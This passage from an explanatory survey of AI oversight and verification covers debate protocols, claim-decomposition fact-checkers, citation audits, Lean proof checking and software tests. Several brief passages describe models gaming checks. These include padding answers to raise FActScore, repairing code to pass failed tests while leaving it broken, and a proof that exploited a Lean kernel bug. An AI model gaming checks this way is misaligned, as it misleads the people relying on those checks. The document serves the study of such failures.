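In the debates that Carro and colleagues ran, one model had to defend a false statement to the end. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a protocol in which both models try to find the right answer. Each reads the other's argument, identifies the point their disagreement depends on, and then either keeps its answer or adopts the other model's. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and a weaker model reads the exchange and gives the final answer.

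Jiang and colleagues used 620 expert-level questions that exactly one of two models had answered correctly. Judges were right 62.1% of the time on average with this protocol and 49.2% with debate. The protocol beat debate in 10 of 12 combinations of models and question sets, and the difference was statistically significant in eight of them.

Two other figures make the result less impressive. Judges who read arguments the two models had written separately were right 57.0% of the time, which means much of the advantage over debate came from debate's poor performance. The stronger model in each pair was right 64.6% of the time on its own, so on average, someone who knew which model was stronger could have skipped the exchange and used that model's answer.

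The judge also contributed very little. The two models reached agreement on at least 96% of the questions, and the judge accepted their answer in 605 of 607 cases. In practice, the collaborative protocol was close to the multi-model discussions described earlier, with a judge who approved the outcome. It therefore offers little protection if both models are wrong or if one is trying to mislead the other. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models are honest, whereas debate was meant to work even if one of them isn't. When they tried stronger judges with one pair of models, debate did about three points better than the collaborative protocol.

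### Why the studies disagree

Much of the variation in results probably depends on whether the debaters can tell the judge something new. A judge who can't read the text gains from any accurate quotation. Many of the people in Carro and colleagues' experiment knew little about the topics, while most of the model judges had probably learned the relevant facts in training. Models that are already 85% accurate before the debate have less room to improve than to get worse.

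The judge also has to be able to use what the debaters say. Kenton and colleagues found that debate could lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model as them. Gemma's large drop fits the first case. The human judges fit less well, because they improved despite knowing much less about the topics than the debaters did. But people may be better than small models at judging arguments on unfamiliar subjects. Elasky and colleagues' conditions are more precise than a general comparison of ability, because they concern whether the critic is better than the judge at the particular task and whether the judge checks what it reads.

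The rules of the debate also matter. A critic that is free to agree gives the judge useful information when it does, while a debater with an assigned position will object whether or not there is a mistake. The studies also used different baselines. Carro and colleagues told their consultants which statement to defend, true or false, while Elasky and colleagues' consultants defended answers they had produced themselves. No study has varied all these factors together, so this explanation is still a hypothesis.

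None of these recent experiments tested long arguments with deliberately hidden flaws. In the discussion of the prover-estimator protocol, Irving said that experiments since the original proposal had been too weak to detect obfuscation. Barnes argued for running fewer, deeper debates with well-trained judges, and for testing whether the judges are almost always right, rather than whether they beat a baseline. The judges in the studies by Carro and Jiang and their colleagues were right about 60% of the time, far below that standard.

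## Does checking claims against sources keep answers accurate?

Checking claims against sources catches many errors because it gives a model information it wouldn't get from rereading its own answer. But the checker can search badly, misread what it finds or trust an inaccurate page. In recent tests of AI research tools, nearly every cited link worked, but many of the pages didn't support the claims they were cited for.

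### One paragraph through the pipeline

Most automatic fact-checkers extract the claims from a text, rewrite each one so that it makes sense on its own, search for evidence, judge whether the evidence supports the claim, and combine the verdicts. Suppose that a model writes this paragraph about Anna Keller, an imaginary swimmer:

> Anna Keller was born in Graz in 1931 and swam for Austria at the 1956 Olympics. Two years later she became the first woman to coach the national team. She was the finest swimmer of her generation.

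The facts are right except for one detail: Keller was the second woman to coach the team.

Claim extraction should produce five claims: Keller was born in Graz; she was born in 1931; she swam for Austria at the 1956 Olympics; she became the national coach two years later; and she was the first woman to do so. It should leave out the last sentence, which is an opinion. If the program extracts only "she coached the national team", it drops the false word "first", and no later step can detect the error. People and models often split sentences differently. In *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), human annotators and ChatGPT extracted different numbers of claims from 66 of 277 sentences.

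The program then has to make each claim self-contained. "Two years later she became the first woman to coach the national team" should turn into "In 1958 Anna Keller became the first woman to coach the Austrian national swimming team". The original sentence doesn't specify the year, the person or the sport, and if the program guesses wrong, it searches for the wrong thing. To avoid this, in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026) show the model two sentences on either side and let it skip rewriting a sentence that is still unclear.

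The search for evidence, known as retrieval, may miss the right page or return one about a different person with the same name. Some models also skip the search. *Sources of Truth* (2026) tested three models that could search the web on mental health questions. GPT-5.4 mini searched for only 50.3% of requests, and the answers it wrote without searching still averaged more than 1,300 characters.

Next, a judge compares the claim with the evidence. If the page says that Keller was "among the first women" to coach the team, a careless judge will accept it as support for the claim that she was "the first".

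Even if the judge catches the mistake, combining the verdicts can obscure it. Four of the five claims pass, so averaging gives the paragraph 80%, and a majority vote approves it. *CREDENCE* (2026) describes a stricter rule. If the evidence refutes any part, the whole claim fails, and if any part lacks evidence, the verdict is "not enough information".

### FActScore and SAFE

This way of checking long answers became standard with FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023. As *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) explains, it splits a text into "atomic facts", short statements that each carry one piece of information, and checks each against a trusted source such as Wikipedia:

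FActScore = facts that the source supports ÷ all facts in the text

The score measures only precision, so a model can get 100% by writing one safe sentence. SAFE, which Wei and colleagues published in 2024, also measures recall. The evaluator chooses K, the number of supported facts a full answer should contain, and recall is the answer's supported facts divided by K, capped at 100%. If K is 20, an answer with eight supported facts out of ten has 80% precision and 40% recall, while a one-sentence answer with a single supported fact has 100% precision and 5% recall.

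A model can also raise its score by padding. *Core* (2024) points out that it can add trivially true statements or repeat the claims it is most confident in. If six of ten facts are right, adding ten statements like "Keller was a person" lifts the score from 60% to 80%, even though the four errors remain. The paper proposes counting only facts that are informative and distinct.

FActScore checks each fact separately, so it can also give a high score to a paragraph that is misleading as a whole. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) uses the example of Dick Hanley, a name shared by an American football figure and a swimmer. A paragraph that mixes their lives can score 100%, because each statement matches what Wikipedia says about one of the two men.

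### When does splitting a claim help?

Splitting a claim helps when strong evidence for most of it would otherwise hide a false detail. *CREDENCE* describes a three-part medical claim in which two parts had good support but the direction of cause and effect was in doubt. A checker that read the claim as a whole gave too much weight to the two well-supported parts.

Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, tested what else splitting claims requires. They split 399 complicated rumours from Twitter into 1,169 sub-claims, and annotators labelled each sub-claim and marked the news passages that settled it. They then used a model to judge the original rumours from different combinations of this material. The scores are macro-F1, where 1 is perfect.

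| What the model received | Score |
|---|---|
| Whole claim, all the evidence | 0.564 |
| Sub-claims with correct verdicts, all the evidence repeated for each | 0.587 |
| Sub-claims with correct verdicts, matched evidence for each | 0.627 |
| Sub-claims without verdicts, matched evidence for each | 0.549 |
| Sub-claims with a model's verdicts, matched evidence for each | 0.596 |
| Sub-claims with a model's verdicts, all the evidence repeated for each | 0.434 |

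Splitting a claim into parts clearly improved on checking it whole only when the parts had both matched evidence and correct verdicts. That result is a best case, because people had picked the passages and supplied the verdicts. When a model gave its own verdicts on evidence people had chosen, the score was still higher than for the whole claim, but it varied a lot between runs. On a larger collection of claims with neither matched evidence nor verdicts, splitting lowered the score from 0.755 to 0.688.

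Splitting claims should help weak checkers more than strong ones, since a strong model can track several details at once, but the evidence for this is thin. *CREDENCE* reports gains with a small model, while *MiniCheck* (2024) found almost no change for GPT-4. But *MiniCheck* also tested smaller specialised checkers, and splitting improved some and made others worse. It also made checking two to four times as expensive, and the paper advises against splitting until it brings a clear benefit. In *Think Right, Not More* (2025), splitting made checks of numerical claims less accurate, mainly because some sub-questions concerned side issues and distracted the model from the main point.

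The number of sub-claims a text is split into also affects accuracy. Suppose a text passes only if all its sub-claims pass, and the judge accepts a true sub-claim 98% of the time. If the judge's errors are independent, an entirely true text will pass about 85% of the time when split into eight sub-claims, but only 63% of the time when split into 23. Magomere and colleagues found a similar pattern. FActScore's prompt produced an average of 22.9 sub-claims per text and led to a macro-F1 of 65.5 out of 100, while a model they trained to split claims produced 8.1 and reached 71.8. A different prompt achieved about two-thirds of that gain without training, producing 8.3 sub-claims and scoring 69.8.

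The best size for a sub-claim also depends on the checker. In *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025) found that one small checker's confidence was highest when each sub-claim contained two facts, whereas FActScore aims for one. They trained a program to keep splitting claims only while the checker's confidence rose, which increased accuracy by an average of 12 percentage points in their tests. In tests by Magomere and colleagues, the same method did hardly better than FActScore's prompt, though the method used a different checker from the others tested.

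### Checking the work of research agents

A research agent is a model that searches the web over many steps and writes an answer or report from what it finds. In *Inference-Time Scaling of Verification*, Wan, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave 90 tasks to an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and it failed about half of them. Two annotators compared the failed runs with human solutions and listed 555 separate mistakes, or about 12 per failed run. In the largest group, which concerned finding sources, the agent consulted the wrong evidence or relied on searches that were too general. The next largest group was reasoning errors, such as jumping to a conclusion. The rest were misunderstanding the task, errors in carrying out actions, and running out of steps.

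DeepVerifier uses these categories as a checklist because an agent's run averages 8.2 million tokens, far too many for a model to reread. One model summarises the run, marks steps that resemble known mistakes and writes up to three questions about them, such as whether a particular page contains a particular figure. An agent looks up the answers, and a judge then rates the original answer from 1 to 4.

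Wan and colleagues compared this design with two simpler ones on 90 web-research answers, of which 42 were wrong. Their published percentages correspond to these counts:

| Checker | Wrong answers caught (of 42) | Right answers rejected (of 48) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepVerifier | 30 | 10 |
| Agent that checks the whole answer at once | 20 | 3 |
| Judge that looks nothing up | 6 | 0 |

DeepVerifier caught the most errors but also rejected the most right answers. It gave 68 correct verdicts, only three more than the agent that checked everything at once. The judge without access to sources missed 36 of the 42 wrong answers, which is strong evidence that looking things up helps catch errors.

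When the agent used DeepVerifier's feedback to try again, its accuracy on 165 tasks rose from about 52% to 60% after four rounds, then fell to about 59% after ten. In later rounds, the agent corrected few wrong answers and kept changing some right ones to wrong ones. On a Chinese search benchmark, accuracy rose from 41% to 47% after two rounds, then fell back to 41% after the third. Some of the gains may have come from the extra attempts rather than the feedback.

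*FINEVERIFY* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) chooses among several answers instead of repairing one. A model turns the question into a list of requirements, searches for evidence on each, and marks each requirement as supported, contradicted or not found. The method then selects the answer that meets the largest share of requirements. Searching separately for each requirement provides the matched evidence that Akhter and colleagues found important.

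With four attempts per question, FineVerify raised GPT-5 mini's average accuracy on four search benchmarks from 59.2% to 67.4%. A majority vote over the same attempts reached only 60.1%, because on hard searches the right answer may appear just once. The best simpler method, which asks the model to read all four answers and write a final one, reached 66.3%. With Gemini 3 Flash, the two methods were nearly tied, at 76.9% and 76.8%, but FineVerify cost less than the simpler method and its advantage grew with more attempts. On one benchmark of hard-to-find facts, its accuracy rose from 49.5% with one attempt to 70.0% with 16, while the other methods levelled off.

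Checking every requirement is useful because a wrong answer can meet many of them and easily look right overall. In a small manual review, wrong answers from GPT-5 mini met 43% of the requirements, according to the model's own checks, and wrong answers from Gemini 3 Flash met 81%. Accuracy also depends on how the program treats missing evidence. Counting "not found" as a pass lowered GPT-5 mini's accuracy on the benchmark of hard-to-find facts from 60.5% to 50.5%.

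FineVerify also exposed ten errors in a sample of 200 questions from that benchmark. One question was about an article whose author had supposedly won an architecture medal. FineVerify found no evidence for this, and the author and the medallist were in fact two people with the same name.

### Does the cited source exist?

A citation check can test whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim, whether it is reliable, and whether the claim is true. A claim can pass some of these tests and fail others. If a real newspaper article wrongly called Keller the first woman to coach the team, a sentence that repeated the error and cited the article would have a genuine source that supports it, but would still be false. A true claim can also link to a page that never mentions its subject.

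Software can often settle whether a source exists. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the links given by ten models and research agents and found that between 5% and 18% did not open. To separate dead pages from invented ones, they looked for each broken link in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. Between 3% and 13% of all links had no record there and had probably never existed. The true share of invented links could be somewhat lower, because the archive doesn't save every page.

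An 83-line program that models could run to check their own links cut GPT-5.1's broken links from 16.0% to 0.6%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 6.1% to 0.1%. The program couldn't classify 10% to 20% of the links, often because the site blocked automated visits. Most of those links opened in an ordinary browser. A weaker model ran the same program but kept proposing links that the program had already flagged.

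Invented references also reach published research. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found nearly 300 papers with at least one invented reference at three leading language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched databases for the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. Because some real references also fail to match, they measured how far the unmatched rate had risen since before ChatGPT. By August 2025 the increase was between 0.2% and 1.9% of references, depending on the collection, and they estimated about 147,000 invented references for the whole year. Peer review removed few of them. When preprints with unmatched references were later published in journals, 85.3% of those references remained.

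A checking program can be wrong. İlter reported in January 2026 that 17.0% of the references in 50 survey papers could not be traced. In November a corrected version, *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026), put the share of invented references at 0.14% (13 out of 9,012). The original program had read the references from PDF files, where lost spaces and stray text made real identifiers look fake. The new audit used the papers' source files and counted references that were not found separately from those that could not be checked.

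Most of the 13 references combined parts of real publications with invented details, such as a real subject with made-up authors. Two had the correct identifier of the paper they distorted, so looking up the identifier seemed to confirm them. An automatic comparison of authors flagged only two of the nine references that mixed real and invented details, and İlter had to find the rest by reading the entries.

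Exact rules are therefore best for narrow questions, such as whether a link opens, whether an identifier belongs to the named paper, or whether a quotation appears word for word on the page. They give the same result each time, and when they fail, as İlter's did, someone can find the faulty rule. Deciding whether a passage supports a paraphrase takes judgment. Rules and judgment can also be combined, as in FineVerify, where a model judges each requirement and a fixed formula adds up the results. This was at least as accurate as letting the model choose the final score.

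### Does the source support the sentence?

Citations in AI-written reports far more often lead to a real page that doesn't support the claim than to a page that doesn't exist. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models search the web and write cited reports, then fetched the cited pages and used another model to compare them with the text. For the 11 leading commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic. But the page supported the report's specific claims in only 39% to 77% of cases. Claude Opus 4.5 did best and GPT-5 mini worst.

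Cited pages supported fewer of the models' claims when the models could search more. For GPT-5.4, the share of claims supported fell from 79% with a limit of two tool uses to 17% with a limit of 150. For Claude Opus 4.6, it fell from 80% to 58%. Onweller and colleagues suggest that the models confuse facts when they have too many pages to combine.

Their method may exaggerate the problem. It applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, even though the citation may be intended for only some of them. It also checks each claim against one page at a time, so a sentence that correctly combines information from two pages can fail both checks. If longer searches produce more sentences like these, part of the decline comes from the way it was measured.

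*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traced errors through three open research systems in which several models pass information along. In the best system, 58.7% of the final-report sentences that needed a citation had one that supported them, compared with 28.5% and 7.1% in the other two. That system's extracts from single documents were wrong or misleading 3.8% of the time, but in notes that combined several documents, 70.8% of the sentences tested contained an invented claim or a citation mistake.

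The model that wrote the final report introduced most of the errors that readers would see. About 30% of its errors were unsupported claims, and the rest were citation faults, such as a missing citation. Giving this model the original extracts instead of the notes raised the share of properly supported sentences from 64.5% to 69.7% on a larger set of questions. Adding one line to its prompt that told it not to use information without a citation worked equally well. Both gains are small compared with the uncertainty in the figures.

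Estimates of how often sources support the claims in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, vary widely. Petrova (2026), in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries*, reports an analysis in which one claim in nine lacked support from its sources. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), which covered only medical questions, found that the cited pages supported 47.1% of the 12,175 statements it could check. Another 4,996 factual statements had no citation. Differences in subject and in how strictly each checker defined support could explain much of the gap.

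Error rates also depend on whether whole responses or individual statements are counted, because a single unsupported sentence can make a long response fail. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues in which 50% to 90% of responses from seven models contained something that the cited sources didn't fully support. For GPT-4o with web search, however, only about 30% of individual statements lacked support.

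### When the source is wrong

A claim can pass every test so far and still be false. The 1543 chatbot's belief about the sun would pass if its only sources were church texts. Someone also has to check whether the source is reliable, and studies of AI search suggest that many sources are doubtful. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of research on how AI search selects its sources, cites one study in which 71% to 86% of cited sources were credible, depending on the assistant and the topic. In another, a detector labelled about 16% of 19,154 cited pages as AI-generated. Such detectors make mistakes, but if the labels are right, a model may be checking its claims against text that a similar model wrote.

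Finding the same claim on several sites helps only if the sites didn't copy it from one another. Copied mistakes make agreement much weaker evidence, just as errors shared between models do. The pages match whether or not the sites copied, so the checker has to find out where each site got the claim.

Copying can make an invented source look real. The last step in the audit by Zhao, Wang and colleagues accepted a reference if Google Scholar showed several papers citing the same title. This step kept real works that the databases had missed, but it would also accept an invented paper once enough authors had copied the reference from one another.

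## How much can proof checkers and software tests guarantee?

A sound proof checker accepts only correct proofs, so any statement it verifies is true, although it may not be exactly what people meant to prove. Software tests guarantee less, because a program can pass all of them and still fail on an input nobody tried. Models that check ordinary written proofs also make mistakes. In one large trial on open problems, most of the proofs a model approved were wrong.

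### From a certificate to a proof

Bowers and Ludäscher's *Towards Trustworthy AI Results using Evidence Structures* describes a conversation in which a user asked Claude whether 474,397,531 is prime. Claude ran a short program that tried every possible divisor up to about 21,780, and answered yes. The user still had to trust the program, so Claude then produced a certificate, which is evidence that anyone can check without trusting whoever found it.

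The certificate for the number N gives the factorization N − 1 = 2 × 3 × 5 × 251³ and a second number, a = 46,305,020. The user checks that a^(N−1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by N, and that a raised to the power (N−1)/2, (N−1)/3, (N−1)/5 or (N−1)/251 does not. The powers of a therefore leave N − 1 different remainders before they repeat, and none of those remainders shares a factor with N. The remainders must include every whole number from 1 to N − 1, so N is prime. The check takes a few hundred multiplications.

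That argument is in ordinary words, and a reader could overlook a mistake in it. So Claude also wrote it in Lean, a language in which statements and proofs are code that a computer can check.

Lean checks proofs with a small program called the kernel. The kernel accepts a proof only if every step follows a fixed list of rules, which lead only from true statements to true statements. A proof that starts from true axioms therefore can't end in a false statement. This property, called soundness, holds whether the proof came from a mathematician, a lucky guess or an attempt that followed a million failures. Persuasive writing doesn't affect the result either, though it can in a debate before a judge.

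The drawback is that the kernel also rejects correct arguments that leave anything out. Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) describes a short, well-known proof about randomised algorithms. Claude formalised the main argument without much trouble, though very short inputs needed separate treatment. The laborious part was proving that a computer can quickly carry out a few simple operations on strings of zeros and ones, a fact so obvious that the written proof didn't mention it.

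### Proposing, checking and repairing

A model writes Lean code and runs it. If a step fails, Lean returns an error message with the location and what remains to be proved there. The model repairs the step, or splits it into smaller statements, and tries again. The checker locates the mistakes, whereas in self-correction the model has to find them itself.

Some systems add more loops around this one. The pipeline in *10 Problems* starts with a written proof, and a model from a different family grades it. Reasoning models then work with coding models to formalise the proof, and an inner loop breaks difficult steps into subproblems.

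Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (September 2026) announced that Claude had written the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem, working largely on its own for 11 days. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ if n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's original proof was 129 pages long, while Claude's had 13 million lines of code and 29,500 intermediate theorems. If a model had a 99.9% chance of getting each of those theorems right and nothing checked them, its chance of getting them all right would be about one in 6.6 trillion. A sound checker rejects each faulty proof, so the model has to try again and later theorems can't build on the error.

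Fermat's Last Theorem already had a proof to follow, but the later results were new. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found the proof with Claude and published it as 17 million lines of Lean, without a human-readable paper.

### The proofs of VP ≠ VNP

Three days later, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of another famous conjecture, each with a Lean version. The conjecture concerns two calculations on a square table of numbers. If the rows are a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger tables, both calculations use every product that takes exactly one entry from each row and each column. The permanent adds all these products, while the determinant adds half of them and subtracts the other half.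 A table with 20 rows has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ such products.

The determinant can be computed without listing all its terms. In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no such shortcut. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that VP contains the families of polynomials that a reasonably small number of additions and multiplications can compute. VNP contains everything in VP and also the permanent, so the two classes differ if the permanent is outside VP.

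Anthropic's proof shows that the permanent of a table with n rows needs at least this many operations:

2^(k × (log n)^(4/3)), for some constant k greater than 0

With base-2 logarithms, a polynomial such as n^c equals 2^(c × log n). As n grows, (log n)^(4/3) eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of log n, so no polynomial number of operations is enough to compute the permanent. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that OpenAI's proof has 5/4 in place of 4/3, which gives a slightly weaker bound. Both bounds are far below the roughly 2ⁿ operations that the best known method uses, so the exact number needed is still unknown.

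Faisal (2026) reports in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* that Anthropic's Lean version of the claimed proof has about 73,000 lines in 324 files and accompanies a 70-page paper. Aaronson considers this kind of checking well beyond what journals normally require. But it covers only the theorem in the code. The result doesn't settle the more famous question of whether P equals NP, which is about ordinary computer programs. Those programs can do things that additions and multiplications alone may not be able to do.

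Experience so far supports relying on Lean. The computer scientist Aaronson noted in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that no AI result with a Lean certificate had needed to be retracted, whereas several without one had been withdrawn. In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. Three of the papers without Lean code were later found to contain a sign error, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, Xena. This record covers only a few months, and results that are easier to formalise may also be less likely to contain errors.

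### How people checked the Riemann proof

A proof that passes in Lean still needs further checks. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes what volunteers did in the day after Alpöge's release. They first checked that the statement was right, which was easy because experts had already vetted a version in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge had proved was identical to Mathlib's. Finally, the volunteers exported the raw proof and ran it through several checkers written by different people in different programming languages.

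Compiling a proof can itself be difficult. Buzzard's own computer ran out of memory compiling the Fermat proof, and he made no claims about the proof until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

Using several checkers guards against mistakes in the kernel. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the proof exploited a missing check in Lean's kernel. The proof also passed a week-old copy of nanoda, an independent checker, because of an unrelated bug that nanoda's developers had already fixed. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after they received the report.

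In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Machine Logic, 2026), Lawrence Paulson, who works on a rival proof assistant, compared using a second checker to towing a spare car that breaks down at the same time as the first. He knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that a kernel had let through. Two days later, de Moura reported that an AI system had found more mistakes in Lean's kernel and that nanoda caught all of them. That favours using a second checker if it is up to date and doesn't share the first one's code. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because it had copied the faulty part of the kernel's design.

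Lean now comes with a checker called con-leche. Claude wrote both the program and a proof that it never accepts a contradiction. De Moura (2026) acknowledges in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that some trust is still necessary. The proof assumes that ordinary set theory is consistent, the official kernel checked the proof, and the software that turns con-leche into a running program could have faults. A fault in that software is less likely to go undetected because con-leche has also been translated into another programming language. The volunteers ran both versions on the Riemann proof.

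Researchers worried that a model might look for such bugs instead of proving what it was asked to prove. Breitner, who supervised the work on con-leche, had not seen a model do this without explicit instructions (*Riemann con leche*, 2026).

### When the formal statement is wrong

Lean can check that a statement has been proved, but not that the statement is the one its author intended. Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. In Lean the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

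People would soon notice this mistake because nobody could prove the statement. Mistakes that make a statement easier to prove are more dangerous. If a translator adds a condition that no number satisfies, such as "for every natural number less than zero", Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion. The proof is valid but gives no information about the original question.

A successful proof can be evidence that a complicated statement is right. The classification of finite simple groups is the theorem that every object of a certain kind belongs to a known list. Axiom, an AI company, has announced a Lean proof whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all. But if one of the listed groups were defined wrongly, the real group would probably be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false and impossible to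 prove. This reasoning doesn't cover every error, since a mistake in the definition of a simple group could narrow the theorem and still leave it provable.

A project can also prove less than its title promises by adding axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof. For example, *p_ne_np*, a project listed on Reservoir, offers a "machine-verified" proof that P ≠ NP. The proof has no gaps, but it adds two axioms, so it establishes the result only if both are true. Lean users can guard against this with Comparator, also listed on Reservoir, which compares a proof with a trusted copy of the statement and rejects the proof if it uses any axiom that isn't on an approved list. The official Lean guide recommends Comparator for any proof that could be malicious, including AI-written proofs that nobody has reviewed.

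Automatic translation into formal language used to be poor. Wu and colleagues reported in *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (2022) that a model perfectly translated 25.3% of a set of competition problems. Models have improved greatly since, but the task is hard even for people. *ReForm* (2025) found errors of meaning in up to 38.5% of formal statements written by experts. Both figures are for statements, which are much shorter than proofs.

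Sometimes the code covers only part of a paper. In OpenAI's October release, 290 theorems came with Lean code, and for about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that it did. One of these papers proves a conjecture from 1960 in full generality, but its code proves only a corollary. Someone who sees "checked in Lean" on such a paper could easily assume that the main theorem was checked.

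A written proof can also differ from the formal one even when both reach the same conclusion. In September OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that the formal proof, in Lean, doesn't follow the written argument. If this is right, the Lean theorem is still proved, but the Lean code gives readers no reason to trust the written argument for why it is true.

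Bastounis and colleagues also proved that no computer program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical writing. This doesn't prevent an expert from checking a particular text, but the work grows with the number of new definitions. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large effort to formalise mathematics but warn that doing it carelessly would probably cause lasting damage.

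### What a passed test is worth

Most software has no formal proof. Programmers instead run it on chosen inputs and compare the results with what they expect. Suppose a program treats every year divisible by four as a leap year. It passes tests for 2000, 2023 and 2024, but it is wrong about 1900. Testing every input is rarely possible. A program that adds two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ pairs of inputs.

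The value of a passed test depends on how many wrong programs pass it and also on how many right ones there were to begin with:

share of accepted answers that are right = (share right × pass rate of right answers) ÷ (share right × pass rate of right answers + share wrong × pass rate of wrong answers)

Suppose a model writes 10,000 candidate programs for a hard problem and 1% are right. A test passes all 100 right programs and 1% of the 9,900 wrong ones, which is 99 programs. About half of the programs that pass are therefore wrong, even though the test stops 99% of wrong programs. The table shows how this fraction changes with the difficulty of the problem and the strength of the test.

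| Candidates that are right | Wrong candidates that pass | Accepted, right | Accepted, wrong | Share of accepted that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 1,000 | 90 | 8% |
| 1% | 1% | 100 | 99 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10 | 100 | 91% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 100 | 10 | 9% |
| 1% | 0% | 100 | 0 | 0% |

In every row of the table except the last, which is a sound proof checker, the same test becomes less trustworthy as the problems get harder, and hard problems are where people most want a long search. Stroebl and colleagues showed that, for imperfect checkers in general, writing more candidates doesn't help.

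A second test helps if it has different gaps. If it also passes 1% of wrong programs and its errors are independent of the first test's, only about one wrong program in the example passes both. But if one programmer wrote both tests and forgot about 1900 each time, the second adds nothing. Letting a model repair its program after failed tests can raise the pass rate of wrong programs, because the model can fix the cases that failed and leave others broken. The same problem is more serious when a model is trained on test results.

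Studies of real programming tasks have found many cases where incorrect code passes its tests. SWE-bench asks models to fix reported problems in open-source software and counts a fix as correct if it passes a set of tests. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025), Wang, Pradel and Liu found that 7.8% of the fixes counted as correct failed other tests written by the software's own developers. Almost 30% behaved differently from the human fix on some input, although many of those differences were harmless.

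METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked software maintainers to review AI-written fixes that had passed the tests. The maintainers would have rejected about half, according to *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). Some of the rejections were about code quality, so this figure isn't an error rate. The models dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, and newer ones may do better.

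A formal proof can replace tests by showing that a program meets a written requirement on every input, but the requirement has to be complete. A program that returns an empty list meets the requirement "the output is in order", so a definition of sorting must also say that the output contains the same items as the input. A proof also covers only the parts of the software that someone has verified. *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026) describes a project in which testers fed a program 105 million automatically generated inputs. They found no memory faults that an attacker could use, but they found a bug in the software that runs Lean programs and a way to make an unverified part of the project stop working.

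### Models that check written proofs

Most mathematical proofs are still written in ordinary language, and a model can grade them without translating them into a formal one. DeepSeekMath-V2, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in November 2025, includes a model trained to do this. The grader lists the problems it finds in a proof and gives a score of 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor gaps and 0 for one with a fatal error. It could give a flawed proof the correct low score but invent the faults it listed, so DeepSeek trained a second model to confirm that the faults were real. This raised the average quality score of the grader's reports from 0.85 to 0.96, but the second model also assigned those scores.

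For the hardest problems, DeepSeekMath-V2 wrote many proofs, revised the best ones and stopped when a proof had passed 64 checks. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a difficult university competition. The checks aren't independent, though, because they all come from one model, which can miss the same error every time.

Competition problems have known solutions and usually clear wording. Google DeepMind tried a harder test with Aletheia, a system in which one part writes a proof, another checks it and a third revises it. The researchers gave it 700 problems listed as open from the collection of the mathematician Paul Erdős. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (2026) reports how people graded 200 of the answers that Aletheia's own checker had let through:

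| Verdict by human graders | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally wrong | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct, but not for the question Erdős meant | 50 | 25.0% |
| Correct for the intended question | 13 | 6.5% |

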